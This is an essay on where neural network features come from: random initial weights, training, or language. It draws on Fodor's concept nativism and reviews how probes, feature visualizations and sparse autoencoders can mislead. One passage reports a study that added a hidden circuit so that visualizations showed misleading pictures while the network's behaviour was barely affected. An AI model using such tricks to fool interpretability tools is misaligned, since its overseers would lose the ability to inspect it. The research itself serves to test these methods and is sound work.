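# Whether neural network features are triggered by inputs, constructed by processing, or acquired through language

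## Features in a neural network, and three places they might come from

A feature is a property of the input that a neural network represents internally, such as whether a photograph contains a face or whether a noun is plural. Features are the basic unit of analysis in interpretability, which studies what networks learn and how they produce their outputs. Researchers can find a feature without knowing where it came from. The network's architecture and random starting weights may already supply it, so that inputs only trigger it. Training may construct it from simpler features. Or the network may acquire it through language, because words in the training data mark that property.

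Where a feature comes from matters to anyone who studies a network's internals, because researchers usually treat a feature as evidence of something the network learned. If the same feature appears in an untrained network, or only in networks trained on captions, the evidence supports a narrower conclusion.

### Layers, weights and training

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers, or vectors. An image enters as the brightness of each pixel, and a text enters as one vector for each word or piece of a word. The numbers then pass through a series of layers, each made of many units. In the simplest design, every unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant of its own, and replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the unit's activation. A layer's activations form a new vector, which goes on to the next layer.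 If **a** is one layer's activation vector, the next layer's is ReLU(W**a** + **b**), where W is the table of weights, **b** holds the constants, and ReLU replaces negatives with zeros. Without ReLU or something like it, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums.

Convolutional networks and transformers are two variants of this design. Convolutional networks, which classify images, apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so each unit covers one patch. Transformers, the design behind current language models, keep a vector for each word. Each layer adds its output to that vector, so after any layer the vector equals the starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

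The weights start as random numbers. During training, a program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one (the right label, or the word that actually came next), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this a very large number of times. Nobody writes the features in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

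Researchers often save copies of the weights during training. Each copy, or checkpoint, is a complete network that will run on any input, so they can check when a feature first appears. An untrained network is one whose weights are still random or have been randomised again after training. It has layers, connections and ReLU steps, and it turns every image or sentence into activations, as a trained network does. Those activations may already differ from one kind of input to another.

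### A feature as a direction

Some features can be found in a single unit. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the image classifier InceptionV1 and found units that each respond to curves of a particular orientation. They also describe a unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic, and its activation alone doesn't show which of these things is present. Olah and colleagues therefore treat features as directions, which are weighted combinations of the units in a layer. A single unit is the simplest case.

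In a layer with three units, the direction (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) might stand for "furry". The feature's strength on a given input is the dot product of the activation vector with that direction, calculated by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results.

| Input | Activation vector | Strength of "furry" |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (3, 0, 3) | 2 + 0 + 2 = 4 |
| Leather sofa | (3, 3, 0) | 2 − 1 + 0 = 1 |
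| Bicycle | (0, 3, 0) | 0 − 1 + 0 = −1 |

The direction separates the dog from the sofa, which the first unit cannot do by itself because its activation is 3 for both. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) gives separate names to the pattern in the input (furriness), the feature vector (the direction), and the feature activation (the 4, the 1 or the −1). Furriness comes in degrees, so a higher feature activation can mean more fur. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that many features do not come in degrees. A high activation for a Golden Gate Bridge feature would measure how strongly the network represents the input as being about the bridge.

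One reason a network might represent features as directions is that each unit in the next layer computes a dot product between the activation vector and its incoming weights. If those weights line up with the "furry" direction, the unit extracts furriness in a single step. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument and adds that features in a more tangled form would generally take several layers to extract. The paper describes the activation vector as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its strength. Only this final step is linear, and the computation that turns pixels into a score of 4 for "furry" can be as complicated as the earlier layers allow.

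Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, tested vector addition in a trained image network. They added the network's vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball, and the sum was close to the vector for a picture containing both. Photographs of a real dog and a real cat gave the same result. Across ten further examples, the match was well above a baseline, while adding the raw pixels produced no such effect. Ten examples is a small sample, and whole scenes are a coarse test of individual features, but the result is what we would expect from the direction account.

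The idea that each feature corresponds to one direction remains a hypothesis, with known exceptions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites recent work on interpretable features with more complicated geometry. Researchers also sometimes fail to find how a network represents a feature. OpenAI reported that CLIP, a network it trained to match images with their accompanying text, can often recognise a photograph taken in San Francisco. Its researchers found no San Francisco unit, and could not break the city down into units for "California" and "city" either. They suspected that a direction or some more complex shape represented the city, but did not find one.

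### More features than units

A layer can hold more features than it has units if only a few of the features are active at once. This is called superposition, and it requires some features' directions to overlap. A three-unit layer has room for only three perpendicular directions, so a fourth has to overlap with at least one of them. If all features had to be perpendicular, a layer with a few thousand units could hold only a few thousand of them, far fewer than the things that can appear in a photograph or a sentence.

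Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five made-up features, some more important than others, into two dimensions and then recover all five. When the features are active most of the time, the network gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, the network represents four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five, and their directions point to the corners of a pentagon.

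The pentagon works because of the ReLU. Suppose one feature is on at strength 1 and the others are off. The value along its own direction is 1, the values along the two neighbouring directions are 0.31, and the values along the other two are −0.81. The nonzero values for features that are off are the interference. The ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and a small negative constant removes the 0.31s. But if two features that are not neighbours are both on at strength 1, the value along each of their directions is only 0.19, while the value along the direction between them, whose feature is off, is 0.62. No constant can correct this error, so superposition is useful only if such features are rarely on together.

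Real layers can represent far more features. A space of *n* dimensions holds only *n* perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*, so any two features need to interfere only slightly. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes cases by whether the represented features outnumber the layer's dimensions. If they don't, they can avoid overlap entirely, but if they do, they must overlap, and the network may still leave some features out.

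Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from models this small, but InceptionV1 offers a suggestive case. Olah and colleagues found a unit that detects cars in one of its later layers. The next layer has no equally clean car unit, and the car feature is instead spread over several units that mostly detect dogs. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two do not appear together.

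### Three things that go by the same name

Much of the confusion about where features come from starts with the word "feature" itself. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that it sometimes refers to a property of the input, such as a curve or positive sentiment, and sometimes to a component of the network, such as a unit or a direction. Philosophers call the property the content of a representation and the component its vehicle. An experiment may show what a network represents without showing what the network uses to represent it, or the reverse.

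A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller model that rewrites a network's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and people also call the dictionary's entries features. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes this as the dominant current usage. It can mislead, because an entry is an estimate of a direction in the network, and the estimate can be bad. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four types of SAE on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. In the more realistic of its two settings, where some features were much rarer than others, three of the four types recovered only 7–9% of the true features, even though they reproduced the activations fairly well. "Latent" is a better name for a dictionary entry because it doesn't imply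 that the network has a matching feature.

Where a feature comes from depends on which sense of "feature" is meant. Faces existed before any neural network, so the origin of that property is not a question for computer science. A latent comes from a researcher's training run. The remaining question is why a given network has a direction that tracks a given property.

Researchers disagree about how strict to be in saying that a network "has" a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input as a feature, but then "cat plus car" would qualify. Restricting the term to properties that humans understand would rule out, for example, a chemical structure that a protein-folding model had picked up before any chemist. They leaned towards properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a unit, and conceded that this is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues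 require both that a feature's activation predict the presence of a concept and that raising or suppressing the feature change what the network does. They add that a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests may be only one of several structures behind refusal. The causal requirement matters for untrained networks, because a unit with random weights can track faces even though the network around it does not yet do anything useful with that information.

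### One example of each origin

In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave the image network AlexNet random weights and, without training it, found that about 250 of the 43,264 units in its last convolutional layer responded more strongly to faces than to other objects. If a face feature in a trained network originates in units like these, then it was triggered, because the architecture and random initial weights provided it and faces activated it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor had earlier argued that experience triggers our basic concepts rather than teaching them to us.

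The car unit in InceptionV1 looks like a constructed feature. Its activation rises when wheel features in earlier layers are active at the bottom of its patch of the image and window features are active at the top. Olah and colleagues found this arrangement in the connecting weights, but they analyzed a finished network. It is natural to infer that training produced the arrangement, but confirming this would require examining the same network earlier in training.

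The standard example of a feature acquired through language is a unit in CLIP that Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) nicknamed the "Spider-Man" neuron in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. It responds to a picture of a spider, an image of the written word "spider", and the comic-book hero, in costume or drawn. The written word looks nothing like the animal, so the link most likely came from a training signal that tied pictures to words. CLIP also has a finance unit that responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and the researchers got the network to classify a dog as a piggy bank by forcing this unit to fire. Neither example proves that language created the feature, because CLIP could have formed a spider feature, for example, from pictures alone and attached the word to it later.

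A network may get different features in different ways. Even a single feature could have more than one source. Random weights might make it respond slightly more to one kind of input, training might strengthen that response, and captions might then extend it to the written word.

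## What each of the three accounts predicts

Fodor's claim that experience triggers our basic concepts came out of an argument about learning. Some of the replies philosophers and psychologists have made over the decades are early versions of the other two accounts, in which training constructs a feature or language supplies it. The dispute is about people, but we can use what each account has to explain there to work out what it predicts about a network.

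In this debate, a concept is a mental representation that expresses a property. DOG expresses the property of being a dog (philosophers write concepts in capitals), and anyone who can think of something as a dog has it. Fodor revised his argument several times between 1975 and 2008. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, distinguish three versions and think the one from 1981 has perhaps had the most impact on cognitive science. Its steps are roughly these:

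1. Learning a concept means forming hypotheses about what the concept applies to and testing them against experience.
2. A learner can state a hypothesis only in concepts that she already has.
3. A primitive concept has no simpler concepts as parts, so she cannot state it in terms of other concepts.
4. Therefore nobody can learn a primitive concept.
5. Most concepts that we express with a single word are primitive.
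6. If people have a concept that they did not learn, it is innate, and experience at most triggers it.
7. Therefore most of the concepts that we express with single words are innate.

Premises 1 and 2 fit the usual laboratory experiment on concept learning. A participant sees shapes of various sizes and colours, finds out which are "daxes", and works out that a dax is anything small or red. She could consider that answer only because she already had the concepts SMALL, RED and OR. The examples changed how strongly she believed it. Fodor called this process belief fixation and denied that it could give anyone a new primitive concept.

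Premise 5 depends on the claim that most words can't be defined in simpler terms. Fodor and his colleagues examined definitions proposed in linguistics, philosophy and psychology and found hardly any that worked, apart from those of terms like "prime number" that mathematicians had defined on purpose. Some words do seem to break down into simpler ones. One computer model of word learning, for example, treats "x lifts y" as "x causes y to go up". Fodor argued that prototypes, or typical examples, also fail because they don't combine properly. For example, the prototype of a brown cow is not the prototype of brown added to the prototype of a cow. Most of the early debate was about this premise, according to a remark in the transcript of a symposium on the puzzle (Niyogi and Snedeker, 2005).

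If the argument works, the concept CARBURETTOR is innate, and so are the concepts of machines that nobody has invented yet. Hilary Putnam objected that evolution could not have anticipated them all. His objection is a good reason to doubt the conclusion, but as Rule and Piantadosi point out, it doesn't show which step is wrong. Fodor himself wrote in 1981 that he didn't expect readers to be convinced and that he wasn't convinced either.

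### Triggering and the doorknob problem

Cain explains in *50,000 Innate Concepts* that, for Fodor, triggering is a brute-causal process and learning is a rational-causal one. When someone learns a concept, her experience gives her evidence about what it applies to. When an experience triggers a concept, it merely causes the concept to become available, much as surgery, a pill or a blow to the head might. An innate concept need not be usable at birth, because its trigger may come later.

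This leaves Fodor with what he called the doorknob problem. People typically get the concept DOORKNOB from encounters with doorknobs. If they learn the concept, this is easy to explain, since doorknobs carry information about doorknobs. But a brute cause needs no such connection to its effect, so a giraffe could trigger DOORKNOB just as well.

Fodor answered in 1998 that being a doorknob partly consists in being the kind of thing that makes minds like ours acquire the concept DOORKNOB. That would explain why doorknobs produce the concept. Shea replies in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content* that this can't be right for every concept. A child gets the concept of a particular person, John, by meeting him, and it is implausible that being John consists in having some effect on other people's minds.

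By 2008 Fodor had come to argue that nobody can learn any concept, even an obviously complex one like GREEN OR TRIANGULAR, because to test whether a word applies to green or triangular things, a learner must already be able to think of things that way. But he no longer inferred that concepts are innate. He proposed that people learn a stereotype, a statistical summary of their experience, which the brain then turns into a concept by a process that psychology cannot describe. *Learning Matters* (Margolis and Laurence, 2011) shows that this position is unstable. The objection to learning concepts applies equally to learning stereotypes if all learning is hypothesis testing, and if people can learn stereotypes some other way, they might be able to learn concepts that way too.

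Other philosophers have looked for a process between reasoning and brute causation. Sterelny, in *Fodor's nativism*, agrees with Fodor that people don't generally acquire concepts by confirming definitions, but denies that experience triggers most of them, because the relevant experience is not arbitrary and the mind has to process it. Antony (2020), in *Not rational, but not brutely causal either*, proposes a third category, "intelligible-causal" processes. Neural network training looks like a candidate because it adjusts weights by arithmetic, without hypothesis testing, but the adjustments depend systematically on what the training examples contain.

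The doorknob problem suggests testing for a face feature in a network trained on images without faces. If the starting weights supply the feature, the network should still have it. If training builds it from examples of faces, their absence should weaken or prevent it, although the network might still build something similar from dolls or masks.

For Fodor, triggering is an event in a person's development that leaves a lasting concept behind, but when a face excites a unit in an untrained network, the weights don't change. Calling a network's feature "triggered" means claiming that the starting weights already contained it.

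### Which premise each reply denies

Margolis and Laurence deny premise 1, that all concept learning is hypothesis testing. In their main example, ZEBRA, someone who sees zebras records their shape, markings and way of moving, and attaches this record to a new mental symbol. She also assumes that animals of one kind share a hidden nature, so if she finds out that the animal she saw was really a horse, she withdraws the label. The record and the assumption together form what Margolis and Laurence call a sustaining mechanism, which keeps the symbol tied to zebras. She never tests a hypothesis about what ZEBRA means. The general equipment is innate, and it would have produced a concept of lions if she had met lions instead. This account also answers the doorknob problem, because the mechanism gets its information from the animals themselves.

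Fodor objected that learning a theory that connects you to something is not the same as learning the concept of it. For example, the ancient Greeks could think about stars even though they thought stars were holes in the heavens. Margolis and Laurence reply that such cases show only that some ways of acquiring a concept are not learning, whereas Fodor needed to show that none are. Their reply seems right, though it leaves open how many of our concepts we learn in the way they describe.

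They also answer the 2008 argument about complex concepts with the example of a dancer who misses a class and then watches the others perform a long routine. She builds up a description of the steps, corrects it each time she watches, and finally realises that she has left out just one move. She gathers all her evidence before she completes the description, so she does not need the finished concept to test it.

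The philosopher Cameron Buckner also rejects premise 1, and his account is the closest in philosophy to the view that training constructs features. His position, which he calls moderate empiricism, allows for innate structure as long as it is general-purpose, and holds that concepts come from experience by abstraction. In his 2018 paper *Empiricism without Magic*, Buckner argued that convolutional networks show how abstraction can work. Some units detect a combination of simpler features in one patch of the image. Others, called pooling units, respond if that combination appears anywhere nearby. Each round of detection and pooling removes some differences in position and pose, so after many rounds, very different views of a chair can produce similar activations. But pooling makes even an untrained network somewhat tolerant of shifts in position, so not all of that tolerance comes from training.

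Shea rejects an assumption he finds behind premises 1 and 6. Fodor assumed that a psychological process leading to a new representation must make sense in terms of what the existing representations mean, as an inference does. He counted anything else as innate. Fodor used the same assumption against neural networks. He said that if their representations are spread across neurons, the theory only describes how the brain implements a mind, and if they are spread across simpler representations, it is the old idea of building complex concepts from primitives.

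Shea holds that features are spread across units that need not represent anything. He uses the example of NETtalk, a 1987 network that converts English text into speech sounds. Before training, the activation vectors in its middle layer formed no relevant groups. After training, they fell into one group for vowels and another for consonants. The activations carried correlational information from the start, since a given activation made some properties of the input more or less probable. But Shea argues that representing something takes more than correlational information, which is everywhere. The vowel group correlated with vowels in a way that later processing used only after the network was trained.

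Shea's case depends on a theory of what makes something a representation, and philosophers have not agreed on one. He applies two such theories to NETtalk and gets the same result from both, which strengthens his case. His example also has a limitation that matters for the language account, because the network was trained on correct speech sounds that people had already identified. Nobody told it to group the sounds into vowels and consonants, but people had supplied the distinctions between individual sounds. NETtalk therefore shows that training can create a representation that the starting weights lacked, but not that a network could do so without human categories.

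Words play a larger part in the developmental psychologist Susan Carey's account of how children acquire number concepts. As Rule and Piantadosi summarise it, children begin with the counting words as empty placeholders. They match some of the words to small sets of objects, then extend the pattern to the rest of the list by analogy between the list and the sets. They end up with number concepts that go beyond any they had at the start. Carey in effect denies premise 2, because the children are working with symbols whose meaning they cannot yet state in their own concepts.

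The philosopher Georges Rey objected that children must have been able to express number concepts all along, and only needed to make them available for use. Carey replied that possessing a concept in this sense is "unproblematic, but empty", because nobody denies that children have the potential to develop the concepts they end up with. Likewise, a network's architecture determines which weights training could reach, so in Rey's sense an untrained network possesses every feature it could ever have. The triggered account is testable only if it is about the features that the actual starting weights provide.

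Carey's number words help to create concepts, but words can also play a smaller or larger role. Margolis and Laurence mention colour, which languages divide up differently even though people everywhere have much the same eyes. Children pick up the local boundaries as they learn to speak. No living person has seen purgatory, so the whole concept of PURGATORY has to come from books, stories and sermons. If language acts on networks in the same ways, removing it would only shift a feature's boundary in some cases, and would eliminate the feature in others.

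### Concepts with parts, and concepts by degrees

Rule and Piantadosi deny premise 5 without offering new definitions. They argue that if the mind is a computer, then a concept is a computation, and computations have parts even when those parts are not concepts. A letter stored in a computer is made of bits rather than simpler letters. DACHSHUND could similarly consist of operations too simple to have names, which might explain why attempts to define words with other words keep failing. The car unit in InceptionV1 fits this view well, since its response comes from weighted sums and nobody would call a single weight a concept. Rule and Piantadosi acknowledge that their reply does not counter the 2008 argument, which no longer relies on premise 5.

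They also argue that human minds can already express any possible computation, so learning a concept cannot enable them to express anything new. This argument doesn't apply to an image classifier that performs the same fixed number of steps on every input.

Their third proposal is more useful for networks. Premise 6 treats having a concept as all or nothing, and Rule and Piantadosi replace this with a quantity:

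degree of possession of *c* = T(*c*) − R(*c*)

Here T(*c*) is the total information, in bits, needed to specify the concept *c*, and R(*c*) is the information the learner still has to extract from the environment.

The text of *The Hobbit*, which contains about 587,000 bits, illustrates the idea. An ordinary word processor can display the book, but someone has to type all of it, so R is almost equal to T and the degree of possession is close to zero. Suppose instead that a program has 19 unlabelled buttons, each of which inserts one chapter. The user only has to supply the right order out of 19! possible orders. This takes log₂(19!), or about 57 bits, so the program already possesses the rest of the book. With a button for each of the roughly 4,850 sentences, the user would have to supply about 52,400 bits, and the program would possess 91% of the text. (The paper gives 36,316 bits and 94%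 because it uses a natural logarithm here instead of base 2.) All three programs can display any text, but they differ in how much of *The Hobbit* they already contain.

An untrained network might possess part of a face feature in the same way. We would then ask how much information training has to add before the network has the mature feature. Rule and Piantadosi suggest estimating R from the number of examples a learner needs and the information in each. They don't say how to calculate T for a real concept, so we can't yet use the formula to calculate a percentage for a face feature. But it is a reason not to treat a weak response in an untrained network as either the whole feature or nothing.

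### Do networks have concepts in Fodor's sense?

Fodor's argument is about concepts, and a feature might not be one. Shea thinks the argument applies equally to simpler representations, so the comparison can go ahead either way. There is also some evidence on whether features are concepts. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Charles Lovering and Ellie Pavlick, 2022) turned several of Fodor's criteria for concepts into tests and applied them to image networks on a simple visual concept-learning task. The tests covered whether the networks' representations were tied to properties of the images (groundedness), separate from each other (modularity), and usable again in different combinations (reusability). The networks succeeded on all three.

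Lovering and Pavlick could not settle whether the representations caused the networks' answers, and concluded that doing so would take new methods for analysing internal states. Their results make it harder to dismiss the comparison between features and concepts, but don't favour any of the three origins, because a network could pass these tests whether its weights started out with the representation or training produced it.

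### When a feature appears, and where the network computes it

The word "triggered" can mislead, because it suggests that a feature is early in two unrelated ways. A feature may be early in training, meaning that it is present at the first checkpoints or before training starts, or early in processing, meaning that the first few layers compute it each time the network runs. Classical empiricists linked the two by supposing that our innate concepts are sensory and that we build all our other concepts from them. Fodor did not link them, since in his 1981 view the concept DOORKNOB is innate even though it is not a simple sensory concept.

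In networks too, researchers can't tell from a feature's layer whether training produced it. Training produces the edge detectors in the first layer of an image network, but Baek and colleagues found face-responsive units in the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet.

This is a particular problem for the constructed account, because a deep unit always computes its response from earlier layers, even when every weight is random. The car unit's connections to wheel and window features are therefore not enough to show that training built it. Improvement during training doesn't prove that new features have formed either, because a network can improve through lazy training, in which the weights barely move from their starting values.

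### What the accounts predict

Researchers can test a feature in four ways. They can look for it in the untrained network, follow it across training checkpoints, trace it through the layers, and check whether a similar network develops it without language.

If the feature is triggered, the untrained network already has it, and training only strengthens it or connects it to the output. The same units or direction should carry the feature before and after training, because a network could have face-responsive units before training and a face feature afterwards that did not develop from them.

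If training constructs the feature, it should be absent or much weaker at the start of training and should form after the simpler features it depends on. Those simpler features should be present in earlier layers, and disabling them should damage the feature built from them. Captions should make no difference, as long as the images and the rest of the training still favor combining the same parts.

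The strong form of the language account predicts that the feature will not form at all without words, which is plausible for the link between a picture of a spider and the written word "spider". A weaker form predicts only that the feature will have different boundaries without words, as colour concepts do. Testing either form requires removing labels as well as captions, because a classifier trained on labels such as "car" and "dog" is also learning from words, one per image. This version of the test can't be run on a language model, because removing language would leave no training data.

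More than one account can be true of the same feature. Shea describes a theory by the psychologists John Morton and Mark Johnson that combines two of them to explain how babies come to recognise faces. Half an hour after birth, babies already prefer to look at moving patterns arranged like a face. They have had no chance to learn this preference, so it is probably innate. It ensures that they see plenty of faces, and a second system uses that experience to learn to tell people apart. Once the second system can recognise a particular person, the initial preference plays no part in recognising them. If something similar happens in a network, a response in the random weights could influence what training builds and then disappear from the finished feature.

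The table shows what to expect if only one account is true of a feature. Mixed results may mean that several are.

| Test | Triggered | Constructed | Acquired through language | What the result would not prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Feature is present | Feature is absent or much weaker | Feature is absent, or lacks the distinction that words mark | Presence does not prove that the trained feature grew from it. Absence does not tell us whether training on images or words supplied it. |
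| Checkpoints | Same units or direction carry it from the first step | It forms after the simpler features it uses | It forms as the network learns from the relevant words | One feature forming before another does not prove that the second depends on it. |
| Layers | No prediction about depth | Earlier layers hold its parts, and disabling them damages it | No fixed depth, but it groups inputs that share a name even if they look different | Dependence on earlier layers does not prove that training built the feature, because random networks have it too. |
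| Removal of language | Feature survives | Feature survives | Feature disappears or its boundary shifts | Survival does not separate triggered from constructed. Loss does not prove that words were responsible if the images or the training task changed as well. |

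## Finding a feature without creating it

All four tests start from a feature that someone has already found. Researchers mostly find features by training a probe to read a chosen property from the activations, searching for the inputs that most activate a unit, or training a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into parts. Each method runs its own optimisation on top of the network and returns a result even when the network has no matching feature, in which case a test of origin would trace something the researcher made.

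### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations while leaving the network itself unchanged. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes

score = **w** · **a** + c

where **a** is the activation vector, and a positive score counts as a yes. Training adjusts **w** and c until the scores match the labels on as many examples as possible. The weights **w** form a direction, so a successful probe supplies a candidate feature. If **w** is the "furry" direction (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and c is −2, the dog scores 2, the leather sofa −1 and the bicycle −3, which is right for all three.

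We can also use the same three vectors to build a probe for something the network does not represent. We could toss a coin for each object and get heads for the dog and the bicycle and tails for the sofa. A probe with weights (−2/3, 1/3, 1) and c = 0 would then identify heads perfectly, giving the dog and the bicycle a score of 1 and the sofa −1. Because the probe has three adjustable weights and there are only three objects, we could find weights to fit any outcome of the tosses.

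The usual safeguard is to test the probe on examples it was not trained on. This would expose the coin-toss probe, but it works less well for language, because the same words recur in new sentences. A probe for parts of speech could do well on new sentences by memorising that "dog" is a noun and "the" is a determiner. Its accuracy would then show only that the activations identify each word, not that they group nouns together.

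In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this. They randomly gave each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags used in the real task. The word kept that tag wherever it appeared, so "dog" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. A probe can succeed at this control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

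The table gives their results, in per cent, for probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes have almost the same accuracy. But the one with 1,000 hidden units learns random tags nearly as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that the layer represents parts of speech. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe is slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it is more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to recognise, which helps the probe predict both real and random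 tags.

Researchers still use control tasks, though the method has critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always gets the same tag in the control task, so the two tasks differ in more than the randomness of their labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.48% on random tags. Judged by selectivity, it would have been the worst of the probes compared, but the paper's other experiments did not support that ranking. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Low selectivity therefore means we can't tell what the probe has exploited, as Barez and colleagues put it in their review, but it doesn't show that a feature is absent.

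A control works best when it tests for the specific shortcut a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an internal state from a model's chain of reasoning will succeed. States early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

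Even a highly selective probe shows only that the information is available. Suppose every unit in the next layer has incoming weights perpendicular to **w**. Moving the activations along **w** would then change nothing in that layer, but the probe would be just as accurate. The labels also come from people. A probe for nouns tests a division linguists had already made, so it is a poor starting point for deciding whether the network acquired that division through language.

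### Feature visualization

Feature visualization needs no labels. The simplest version sorts a collection of images by how strongly each one activates a unit and shows the top few. The other version makes a new image. It starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit, shifts all the pixels in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. The result is approximately

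x* = the image x that maximises a(x) − λR(x)

where a(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Without a penalty, the process tends to produce noisy patterns that people can't recognise. One common kind of penalty grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels.

The penalty changes what the picture shows, as a two-pixel image can illustrate. Let each pixel's brightness run from 0 to 1, and take a unit whose activation is p₁ − 0.5p₂. The unit responds to contrast and is most active when the first pixel is white and the second is black. Now subtract the penalty (p₁ − p₂)². The image that maximizes the result has p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0.75, so the second pixel is light grey. A viewer would probably conclude that the unit detects bright areas, although brightening the second pixel lowers its activation. Real images have many thousands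 of pixels, and the finished picture doesn't show which parts raise the unit's activation and which reduce the penalty.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether a network processes these visualizations in the same way as photographs. They used the last layer of InceptionV1, where each unit stands for a known class, such as cats. If a visualization of the cat unit shows what the network looks for in cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They compared the activations layer by layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is that between photographs of different classes. Through the first two thirds of the network, the visualizations scored close to 0, which means the activations for the cat visualization were about as similar to those for cat photographs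 as the activations for a pizza photograph would be. The similarity rose only in the last third.

This result comes from one network and one visualization method. Geirhos and colleagues chose last-layer units because their correct meaning is known, and the result may not carry over to a curve detector near the input. They also showed that someone can deliberately change the pictures while barely affecting the network's behaviour. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 with a classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images. One unit then responded to feathers in photographs but produced a picture of a doughnut. When they scrambled the pictures for the whole last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

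Better penalties would not remove a more general difficulty. Two functions can have the same maximum and minimum, at the same inputs, and differ almost everywhere else. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for an unrestricted neural network, knowing the inputs that produce the highest and lowest activations does not guarantee a better prediction of the activation for a new input than guessing the midpoint between those two values. This difficulty arises in practice with polysemantic units, since a picture of a cat's face does not show that the same unit also responds to cars.

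They recommend using visualizations to explore a network rather than to confirm a claim about it, and always viewing them alongside real images. This matters for questions of origin because every unit has inputs that excite it most, so the method will produce a picture even for a unit with random weights, and an observer may well see something meaningful in it.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and feature visualization begin with a property or a unit that the researcher has picked. A sparse autoencoder proposes the directions itself. It takes an activation vector **x** and computes

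**z** = ReLU(W_enc **x** + **b**_enc)

**x̂** = W_dec **z** + **b**_dec

The first step is the encoder, which determines how active each latent is. Most entries of **z** should be zero. The second is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation vector by adding up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its activation. Those directions are the columns of W_dec. Training minimises

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

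averaged over many activation vectors. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty that makes it costly to use many latents at once. Some designs enforce sparsity differently. A TopK SAE keeps only the *k* most active latents for each input and sets the rest to zero.

Neither term in the SAE's loss measures whether a latent matches a feature of the network. Suppose that a layer has perpendicular directions for "red" and "triangle", each of length 1, and represents a red triangle as their sum. An SAE with one latent for each would have a sparsity penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 (leaving out λ). A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions would reconstruct the vector exactly with an activation of √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41. If red triangles are common enough, the SAE can lower its loss by giving them their own latent, even though the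 network only added two features together.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., 2026) lists this kind of merging among the known failures of SAEs, along with splitting, in which one concept is divided across several latents, and absorption, in which a general latent doesn't activate in some cases because more specific latents cover them. For example, a latent for words beginning with L may stay inactive for "lion" because another latent covers that word.

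Splitting could be severe for features that aren't single directions. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a circle, which needs only two dimensions. The SAEs kept reducing their loss by covering the circle with more latents, up to dozens, each active on a shorter arc. In a simulation with one such feature among many ordinary ones, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues do not know whether this happens in real networks. When they also varied the points' distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped adding latents early.

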